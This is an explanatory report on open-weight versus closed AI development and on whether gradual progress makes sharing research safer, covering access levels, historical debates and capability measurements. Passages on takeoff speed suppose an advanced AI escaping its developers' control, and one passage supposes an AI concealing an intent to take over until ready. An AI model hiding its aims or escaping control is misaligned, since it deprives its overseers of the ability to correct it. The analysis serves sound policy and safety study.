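# Open and closed development of advanced AI, and whether gradual progress favours sharing research

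## What can be open or closed in AI development

The developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system can publish the research behind it, release the system itself for anyone to download, or keep both private and sell access. Researchers have argued for about a decade over which choice is safer. One long-standing position, the gradualist argument, is that sharing AI is safer than secrecy because AI improves in small steps, so nobody gets far ahead of everybody else and society has time to adapt to each step before the next. Opponents reply that sharing also helps people who mean harm and intensifies the race between developers. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly a developer shares, so it helps to start with how a model is made.

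### Training, weights and what surrounds them

Most leading AI systems are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The model calculates these probabilities through many multiplications and additions, using learned numbers called *weights*. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes the model Kimi K3.1 Pro as "3T-class", which means it has roughly three trillion weights.

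The weights start out random, so the model's first predictions are worthless. Training then repeats one small operation an enormous number of times. The developer's computers run a passage of text through the model, look at the token that came next, and calculate a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of about 1.39, and 0.5 gives about 0.69. The computers calculate whether raising or lowering each weight would shrink the penalty, and shift every weight slightly in that direction. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold whatever grammar, facts and problem-solving skill helped with the predictions. People didn't write the weights by hand and can't read them the way a programmer reads source code, but the weights fit in a set of files, and anyone who has the files can run and alter the model.

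Training a large model takes a great deal of *compute* (computing power), and so does running it. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It can add a skill, or remove a habit that the developer put there on purpose. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes that fine-tuning needs far less compute than the initial training. This is because fine-tuning processes much less text. A model trained on ten trillion tokens might be fine-tuned on ten million, a millionth as much.

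*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer of the weaker model asks the stronger one many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. This requires access only to the stronger model's answers, so outsiders can acquire some of its ability even if its developer keeps the weights private.

Finally, there are *safeguards*, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Some are in the weights, where the developer has fine-tuned the model to refuse certain requests. Others work outside the model, by filtering questions and answers, monitoring what users do, and banning accounts. A filter on the developer's servers does nothing once somebody runs the model on a different machine, and more fine-tuning may remove the refusals trained into the weights.

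### The things a developer can share

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees", rather than a yes-or-no matter. A lab can share some things more fully than others. He pointed out that even the most open labs of the time could have gone further, for example by putting always-on webcams and microphones in their offices and letting outsiders listen to management meetings.

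Research findings and algorithms are the most familiar things a lab can share or withhold. A rival who reads that a training method works doesn't have to discover it, but still has to write the code, gather the data and pay for the compute. In *Clopen AI* (2016), the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna thought papers and data were less dangerous to share than code, because a result is hard to reproduce from the paper alone when so much depends on how the researchers tuned their settings. Sharing the code removes some of that difficulty. In this report, *open research* means publishing methods, algorithms, code and findings. It is separate from releasing weights, and a lab can do either without the other.

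Weights save the recipient much more, because anyone who downloads them gets the trained model without paying to train it. Neither Bostrom's list nor Krakovna's has a separate entry for weights, although the public dispute of 2026 is mostly about them. Krakovna feared the release of all the code needed to run a very advanced AI, because anyone with enough computing power could start it up, and shutting it down again would be difficult. For a model trained in the way described above, this worry applies to the weights at least as much as to the code.

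A developer can also be open about less tangible things, such as its safety methods, what its models can do and what it expects them to do next, and its own goals and governance. Krakovna classed goals and forecasts as "strategic" rather than technical information. Bostrom thought sharing safety techniques was plainly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else. He also favoured openness about goals, because it should help projects whose aims many people like, and because a developer that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners. He was torn about disclosing capabilities, which lets governments and the public prepare but may also spur competitors on. He was least favourable to sharing science and source code in the long run. He thought it mostly beneficial in the near term, but feared that close to the arrival of very advanced AI it would leave the leading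 developer unable to slow down.

These settings are not fully independent. Releasing a model's weights also discloses its capabilities, because anyone can then test the model. But a company can publish detailed test results and safety research about a model without releasing its weights.

### From internal use to full release

Developers can release the model itself to different degrees. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger and colleagues call the choice between open and closed a "false dichotomy". They build on Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which sets out six levels of access based on how developers released their systems between 2018 and 2022. The levels differ in how much an outsider can do with the model and how much of that access the developer can still withdraw.

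At the closed end, a developer uses the model only internally. Outsiders may not know that it exists, and if they do, they depend on examples the company chooses. Solaiman puts Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher here, as they were when announced. The developer can still reverse any decision about the model, or even delete it.

A developer may then give access to a few vetted partners, such as academics or security testers, who can look for flaws before the public release. The developer can end their access if they work through its servers, but it has much less control if they receive the weights themselves. Solaiman warns that researchers share things within their circles, and that a developer cannot fully monitor who passes a login or a file to whom.

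Most people use AI through a public service, either a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model. A chat page lets a user type something in and read the output, while an API also lets outsiders build products on the model, run thousands of tests, and sometimes fine-tune it on the developer's machines and under the developer's rules. A *closed model* is one whose weights stay with the developer, so others can use it only through such a service or not at all. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the case for this "structured access", an idea it credits to Shevlane: the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. The developer can also slow down a suspicious user's requests, quickly add a filter or withdraw the model, but it cannot take back answers the model has already given,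 including any used for distillation. Users can also learn things about the model that the developer has not released. Solaiman mentions that people used software from the research collective EleutherAI to work out the undisclosed sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the data and training code are public. Outsiders can run it in private, study its internals, fine-tune it and share copies. The developer can stop offering the model or release a better one, but, as Simon Hedlin writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and there is no "kill switch". A licence may forbid certain uses, but it restrains companies more than criminals.

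In practice, hardware limits who can run an open-weight model. Some models are small enough for a personal device, while the largest need specialised machines that few people own. Hardware also limits how many users a developer can serve itself. Jacek Krywko, in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026), reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. The company still planned to release the weights within days, which would let other organisations run K3 on their own machines. Releasing weights can thus help a firm short of compute spread a model further than it could alone.

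Full release adds the training data, code and documentation to the weights. With enough compute, an outsider can then retrace how the developer made the model or build a variant from scratch. Full release is at least as hard to reverse as releasing the weights alone.

A developer can also move along this range over time, and can move back towards the closed end until the weights are public. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, studying possible harms between stages. Such plans can fail. Solaiman notes that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked twelve days after Stability AI first offered it as a hosted service. Moonshot planned an equally short interval for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Simon Willison, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), wrote that the model became available on the company's API on 23 October and that Moonshot promised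 the weights by 4 November. TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) that the company had kept its promise. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years, so twelve days of public service may be enough to catch a glaring fault but not much more.

### Open weights and open source

Press reports and company announcements often use "open source" for any model that people can download. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter test for AI. Users must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the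 training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer that cannot share the data must still describe where they came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them.

By this standard most "open" models fall short. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the Initiative asks for. Licences can also be an obstacle. CSET gives the example of Meta's Llama 2, whose terms departed from the criteria for open-source software. Some developers do release more, and Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James gives an example of the research such a release makes possible. Researchers working with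 Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, put new information into the training data and then followed how the model memorised and forgot it. They could not have done this with only the final weights, because they needed the full data and copies of the model saved at different points in its training.

Releasing only a model's weights seems to carry most of the misuse risk of full openness while providing only part of what outside auditors could use. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs the weights and the means to run them, but has little use for a description of the training data. An auditor tracing the source of a bias or hidden flaw may also need the data and code.

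### Who releases what in late 2026

The *frontier*, meaning the most capable models at a given time, is closed and American. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models on 3 December 2026, by the index that Sebastian Raschka used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 and Google's Gemini 4 models are also closed. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Kimi K3.1 Pro led them on Raschka's count, about three months behind the closed frontier, and Hedlin's list of capable ones also includes GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. American companies have been adding open models too. Amazon (2026) released the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December, the same day that NVIDIA announced Nemotron 4, a new open family planned for early 2027. Several US firms release both kinds. Amazon's earlier Nova models are closed, and Google and OpenAI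 keep their strongest models closed but have published the weights of smaller ones, called Gemma and gpt-oss. Even so, Ana Maria Constantin reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the first signatories of a July 2026 industry letter defending open weights.

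## The argument that gradual progress makes sharing safer

OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed today, but it started in December 2015 as a non-profit that planned to give its work away. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the launch statement, in which the founders promised to encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world. They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The copy now on OpenAI's site (OpenAI, 2015) ends the sentence at "as possible", without "safely". The dispute was over how widely AI could spread safely, and the answer came to depend on how fast AI would improve.

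### Many AIs in many hands

OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained their thinking in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted it at length in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a critical essay published six days after OpenAI's launch. Musk said the choice was between many AIs and a small number, and that many was probably better. Altman expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence one day, but said everyone would be able to use them, not just a company like Google. When Levy asked whether this would help Dr. Evil too, Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

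This works only if the AIs doing the checking are about as strong as the one they have to stop, and so only if nobody is very far ahead. Sharing doesn't guarantee that. Altman also told Levy that people who adapted OpenAI's work wouldn't have to share the result. A rich company could therefore take everything OpenAI published, add its own secret work and keep its lead.

Alexander thought the founders were wrong to focus on Dr. Evil. In his view, if Dr. Evil could control the first superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability), that would already be better than anyone should expect. He worried more about a race between Dr. Good, who knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and will test it for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Testing is slow, so Dr. Amoral would win a fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join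 Dr. Good and give him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes each discovery before finishing the safety work, Dr. Amoral can download it and run it right away, so the least careful developer sets the pace for everyone.

How bad this is depends on how fast AI improves. Alexander granted that if AI moved slowly past human level, there would probably be many roughly equal AIs, and people could adjust them until they cooperated. The main worry would then be who controlled them, and he thought OpenAI's plan made most sense in this case. But he feared a *hard takeoff*, in which AI abruptly goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In his own example, an AI is only as smart as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun a month later. In a hard takeoff, there would be hardly any time between the first useful AI and the point where nobody controls it, so giving everyone a copy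 would achieve nothing.

His main reason for expecting this came from evolution. He said it took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with sharp spears, and only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He also thought human intelligence owed a lot to crude changes such as bigger brains, and the birth canal doesn't limit the size of a computer. Once researchers could build something as intelligent as a cow, the rest might be a matter of simulating more neurons. The analogy is weak because much of what happened between spears and nuclear weapons was people passing on what they had learned, rather than brains getting better. If AI progress also depends on passing on knowledge, it matters a great deal who can learn from whom.

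### The emails of 2 January 2016

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's leaders within about two weeks. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind, emailed Musk a link to it and asked for his counter-arguments. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI would not by itself make it safe and might increase the risk to the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) includes the exchange, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

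After Musk forwarded the message, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that he took the essay to be about a hard takeoff in a world where safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. He agreed that in that world, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He thought sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup".

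Sutskever and Musk accepted one half of the argument, that sharing becomes dangerous if progress is abrupt and control is difficult. Sutskever didn't say that progress would be gradual, or that gradual progress made sharing safe. He gave hiring as the reason to share for the time being. OpenAI's founders had also considered exceptions to sharing before the launch. On 20 November 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

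OpenAI (2024) published part of Sutskever's email to show that Musk had known its mission did not mean open-sourcing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The company said it was spreading the benefits through its products instead, including a free version that hundreds of millions of people used. In 2015 Altman had talked as if the choice were between open source and a system that only Google could use.

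### Earlier writers who expected gradual progress

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, defended openness in *Open Source AI* (2008) on the assumption that AI would improve gradually up to human level. He had released one of the first open-source 3-D visualisation programs in 1989, and his fears about doing so never came true. He argued that gradual progress would give the public plenty of time to become familiar with weaker systems, such as voice interfaces and household robots, which would start a real political debate. Even after AI reached human level, he thought an explosive rise might take years or decades more, because a mind has to learn by interacting with the world. He expected that much time to let democratic governments win the race even if the design were public, because they control more technology than anyone else. He accepted that malicious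 or incompetent people might use an open design to build harmful AIs, but argued that benign and competent people should build better ones, which would hold the harmful ones back.

Hibbard had other reasons for openness that don't depend on how fast AI progresses. He saw the people who design and pay for AI as agents of all humanity who are intensely tempted to serve themselves, and he thought transparency was the essential protection against that. He doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly, so he thought the next best thing was to let as many people as possible look for flaws. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, where secrecy has arguably helped. He argued that a small elite gains little by using nuclear weapons, because using them destroys wealth and legitimacy, whereas an elite that used AI selfishly would become more powerful.

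The economist Robin Hanson debated the subject at length online with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could grow unnoticed and then take over the world, partly because AI designs differ too much to trade knowledge. If two AIs both see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it, in what is effectively its own language. In *Shared AI Wins* (2008), Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then settle on common standards. He added that an AI would need a lot of accumulated content as well as a good design, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their improvements.

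Hanson thought the world economy might move, over several years, to a growth rate a hundred or a thousand times faster, so he wasn't predicting slow progress. But he argued that AI developers who share content would speed up together, and he found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the rest. He also described how he could be wrong. There might be twenty deep insights into AI design, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and helps the project just enough to find the next. Together they would multiply effectiveness by 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. If one team could find them all before anybody else caught up, shared content wouldn't help the others much.

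Hanson argued from history when he debated Yudkowsky again in 2011. The first modern humans displaced their rivals almost entirely, and he thought this was because the groups had so few ways to share technology or otherwise help each other. Farming spread more evenly, about half through farmers taking over land and half through locals copying and interbreeding with them. The industrial revolution gave parts of northern Europe an advantage, but they still needed a larger economy, and others could copy them. Three cases are weak evidence, especially when historians disagree about all of them, but they suggest that latecomers do better when they can copy. Yudkowsky answered that AI projects were more like species, which share genes only among themselves. That comparison fits 2011 better than 2026, when developers can fine-tune each other's open weights and distil each other's models.

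Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who worked on the open-source AGI project OpenCog, wrote in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) that their preference for openness was an intuition they could not argue rigorously. They distrusted self-appointed elites and knew from software development that public code gets more criticism. They added that secrecy doesn't reliably keep AI from malicious people, since somebody may take over a secret project's leadership, an outside power may seize it by force, or a member may defect. They thought terrorists had so far made little use of dangerous public knowledge because people who join such groups can seldom turn it into working technology. This argument is weaker if the technology being released is an AI that can supply the missing skill.

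Goertzel and Pitt hoped, more than they predicted, that AI would advance slowly enough for researchers to revise their designs and their ethical theories at every stage. They recommended starting serious work early to bring this about, since the same ideas would produce slower progress with the computers of 2012 than with those of ten years later. They also hoped for a community of AGIs that would correct any member that went wrong. But they admitted that such a community would give no protection if one member underwent a hard takeoff and left the others behind, unless the others responded in time.

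Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions have. The winner of the race would probably be using those resources efficiently already, leaving little room for a sudden explosion. A project that large would also be hard to hide, so governments could find it and stop it if the public demanded it. But he didn't expect many AIs of roughly equal power even if progress was slow. The cost would keep the number small, and the leaders would extend their lead because more intelligence earns more money, which buys more intelligence. He therefore wanted openness mainly so that the public could watch over the few. With a few American companies holding the frontier in late 2026, his forecast looks closer to what has happened than Altman's forecast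 of many AIs.

### The argument step by step

These writers had different aims, and none of them set out the whole gradualist argument, though Hibbard came close in 2008. Put together, it runs like this:

1. AI's abilities rise in steps too small for anyone to leap far ahead.
2. The harms of each step are visible, and society can survive them.
3. Defences and laws catch up with each step before the next one spreads.
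4. Comparable systems in many hands check one another.
5. Sharing helps safety and defence at least as much as it helps people do harm.

Conclusion: sharing AI is safer than keeping it secret.

The third premise does not follow from the first, because small steps can still come too quickly. Suppose a new step reaches the public every six months, and defenders need nine months to deal with each one before starting on the next. They finish with the first step nine months after it appears. The second appears in month 6, but they finish with it in month 18, twelve months after it appeared. The delay grows by three months with each step, reaching eighteen months by the fourth, even if every step is small. The defenders keep up only if they need less time per step than the gap between steps, or if they can work on several at once.

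The first premise also depends partly on what developers choose to do. Hanson expected no runaway leader because groups share. If every lab stopped sharing, the gaps between them might widen, and abilities could appear to jump when one lab revealed its work. A gradualist can use this to argue for openness, because sharing helps create the conditions that make it safe. But then it isn't enough to point out that progress has been gradual so far, since publishing may have made it gradual.

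Gradual progress also makes secrecy less dangerous, because a secretive company can't leap ahead of everyone else. Alexander used this argument against OpenAI's founders. He pointed out that people once feared Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google then outcompeted it. If a company became, say, a quarter as powerful as the government, the government would probably notice and act. To avoid this, the company would have to overtake the government too fast for anyone to respond, which is a hard takeoff. Hibbard was less confident about governments. He thought AI was so complex that companies could easily capture their regulators, and that AI systems could influence voters and consumers through ordinary conversation. That can happen at any speed, so it is a reason for openness whether takeoff is hard or slow.

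### Speed and control

Alexander thought openness pays off only if takeoff is slow and there is no control problem, meaning that people can reliably get AI to do what they intend. The five premises leave out the second condition. Software often does what its programmers wrote instead of what they meant. When Google Maps sends a driver towards a cliff, Google fixes it, but Alexander feared that an AI more powerful than its makers might not let them fix it.

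Altman argued that many AIs would check one another, reasoning that good people would have good AIs. That is reasonable if each AI does what its owner wants, but if it doesn't, the owner's good intentions offer no protection. Copies of one model also share its faults, so a thousand of them may all fail in the same situation.

Speed and control give four combinations.

| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
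|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Sharing looks best. Most people mean no harm, and their AIs can restrain the few that do damage. But secrecy is less dangerous too, because rivals and governments have time to react. | Faults may show while AI is still weak enough to correct. Sharing lets more people look for them, but careless developers get the same flawed designs, and nobody can recall what they have downloaded. |
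| **Fast progress** | Whoever gets there first may gain overwhelming power. Sharing might hand it to Dr. Evil, and secrecy gives it to whoever runs the secret project. | The first AI to take off may escape everyone. Sharing helps the least careful developer get there first. Secrecy helps only if the secret developer is careful and stays ahead. |

The gradualist argument fits a situation where progress is slow and control is easy. Sutskever's email was about fast progress and hard control. Alexander briefly considered fast progress with easy control. He conceded that Dr. Evil would matter in that case, and took this as a reason not to give him the research.

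The case where progress is slow but AI is hard to control is the most difficult to judge. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later critique, concedes that if progress stays smooth even beyond human level, people may have plenty of time to correct their mistakes, whereas a fast takeoff gives them one chance. Slow progress can therefore make up for some of the difficulty of control, but only if the faults are visible and developers stop to correct them. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Alexander writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI, or make its aims match what people want. He also expects that a superintelligent AI that meant to take over would hide this until it was ready, in which case a long series of harmless steps would be weak evidence that it was safe.

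### Access without release

The conclusion compares sharing only with secrecy and leaves out the public services through which most people use closed models. Goertzel and Pitt asked in 2012 whether there was a meaningful middle way between a top-secret installation and open development, and these services are one.

Most of the gradualist argument supports offering a model through a hosted service about as well as it supports releasing the weights. If progress comes in small steps, the public can get used to each step through a chat page. Defenders can use the same model as attackers, and they get more time to catch up because the developer can still block harmful uses.

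Open weights have the advantage when the danger comes from the developer. Customers can't use a company's model to check the company if it can cut them off, and they can't examine the model's internals unless it lets them. Alexander compares people who own their AI to free yeomen, and people who rent it under a company's rules to serfs, although he thinks there are other, harder ways to stay free. This argument about power would apply whether AI improved slowly or quickly. So even if all five premises are true, they make a good case only for wide access. The case for releasing weights also needs a reason why people should not depend on the few companies that provide the service.

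### Whether a hard takeoff would justify secrecy

Neither gradual progress nor a hard takeoff settles whether research should be shared or kept secret. A hard takeoff makes it much more important who develops advanced AI first, but we would still need to know whether a careful developer is more likely to be first when research is secret or when it is open.

If Dr. Amoral discovers the principles first, secrecy protects the careless leader, and more careful outsiders lose their best chance to catch up or to notice that something is wrong. Alexander assumed instead that Dr. Good had discovered them and was keeping them from Dr. Amoral. Hibbard asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good. OpenAI's founders faced this question about the man who sent them the essay. In a September 2017 message listed by Internal Tech Emails, Sutskever told Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create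 an AGI dictatorship". Someone with that concern had little reason to find secrecy at DeepMind reassuring.

Secrecy also has to work if it is to give a careful developer time for testing. The developer loses that time if a team member leaves for a rival, or if the rival makes the same discovery a month later. Bostrom's worry about a leader that cannot slow down without being overtaken therefore applies even when nobody publishes.

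A hard takeoff therefore supports secrecy only if other conditions also hold. Safe AI has to be harder to build than unsafe AI, as Sutskever said, and the people keeping the secret have to be more careful than those they keep it from. They also need a lead long enough to be useful. If so, the case for secrecy is strong, because a mistake may be impossible to correct under a hard takeoff.

The case against sharing applies only to work close to the takeoff. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* opposes OpenAI's whole strategy, but concedes that it is better to share research that is nowhere near superintelligence. Sutskever's plan to share now and close up later follows the same reasoning, but the developer has to know how close the takeoff is. That might be possible if AI improves gradually up to human level and takes off only afterwards, as Hibbard thought it could. If the takeoff starts earlier,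 from a system that still looks harmless, the developer may already have published the research that matters most.

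## What "gradual" means and whether progress has been gradual

The gradualist argument starts from the claim that AI's abilities rise in steps too small for anyone to leap far ahead. People who call progress gradual may mean that it is smooth, without jumps in ability; slow, so that governments, schools and companies have time to adjust; or evenly spread among developers, so that none gets far ahead of the rest. The argument needs all three, and each can be true while the other two are false.

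Progress without sudden jumps can still be fast and uneven. If one lab's AI steadily doubles some ability every month and a rival's doubles it every two months, after a year the first will have improved 4,096-fold and the second 64-fold.

Progress in the board game Go was sudden, but hardly anyone outside the game had to adapt quickly. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by a single company, DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, years before many experts had expected a computer to do so.

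Competing developers can also make large advances at the same time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. According to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and international warnings about cyber risk followed. Because both jumps came in the same month, the two developers stayed fairly even, but their progress was neither smooth nor slow.

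### How fast a slow takeoff would be

In *Takeoff speeds*, the safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined a slow takeoff in terms that people could check against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

Even a slow takeoff would include several years of growth about six times as fast as today's. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%.

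Christiano expected this because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore thought somebody would probably build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that this version would already transform the world. He thought AI that could make the economy grow by 50% a year would probably come years before AI that could make it grow by 100%.

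AI Impacts, a research group, looked for past cases in which output doubled without an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. That favours Christiano's view a little, although estimates of prehistoric output are rough and the evidence comes from economies without AI. AI Impacts also notes that Bostrom used the same words differently. He called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Bostrom would call Christiano's slow takeoff moderate, so people who make the same forecast can seem to disagree.

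Christiano's essay opens by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across many, which treats smooth progress and evenly spread progress together. But his test covers only total output, so it could be met even if one company produced most of the growth.

Economic output may also respond too late to serve as a warning. An AI could take control while the economy was still growing at its usual rate, and companies that reorganise around a new technology may produce less at first. Normal economic growth therefore doesn't show that there is still plenty of time.

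### Steady improvement, sudden success

Even if an AI improves smoothly at each step of a task, it may go quite suddenly from failing the whole task to completing it. If a task has 50 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and the AI gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then it completes the task with probability *p*<sup>50</sup>.

| Reliability at each step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Number of steps it completes half the time |
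|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | about 7 |
| 95% | 8% | about 14 |
| 99% | 61% | about 69 |

For someone who needs the whole task done, the first five-point improvement in reliability hardly matters, but the next four points turn an AI that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds.

The example is simplified, because in real tasks some steps are harder than others and an AI may notice and fix a mistake. But it describes a real weakness. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with individual steps.

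AISI tests models on a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger closed model up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether that step was too hard for it or whether it had lost track of what it was doing. If one hard step is the obstacle, a small improvement could get a later model past it and into the easier steps that follow, which would look like a jump in capability.

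The last column of the table rises much more steadily than the middle one. Each time the AI halves its error rate, it can handle a task about twice as long. The same improvement therefore looks smooth on a chart of task length and abrupt on a chart of success at one particular task. If the task is breaking into a hospital's computers, the risk to the hospital depends on the AI's success rate at that task, which can rise abruptly.

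### What the measurements show

METR's best-known measure tracks the length of tasks that AIs can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve for the AI's chance of success as the tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the AI's predicted chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster.

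On this measure AI has improved fast and fairly smoothly. METR fitted straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic trends to models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the others. But the growth rate has risen. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an update from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a sizable share of their compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

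Growth had not slowed by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest measurements, which use longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. This rate is still tenfold a year. GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about 17-fold in 15 months.

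The rate at which AI time horizons double is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling the uncertainty in human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of task length also may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart could therefore hide an acceleration in real progress, because the earlier gains in task length required less improvement.

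A smooth trend across many tasks can also hide jumps in one field. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling about every eight months, from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The two models with the large jumps came later, in April 2026. Hacking skill matters more to decisions about sharing a model than average skill across all software work.

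The models are weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. So the public may have more time to adjust than METR's chart suggests, at least for work that is hard to specify and check.

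### What forecasters expected

Gradual progress helps people prepare only if they can predict where it is heading. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

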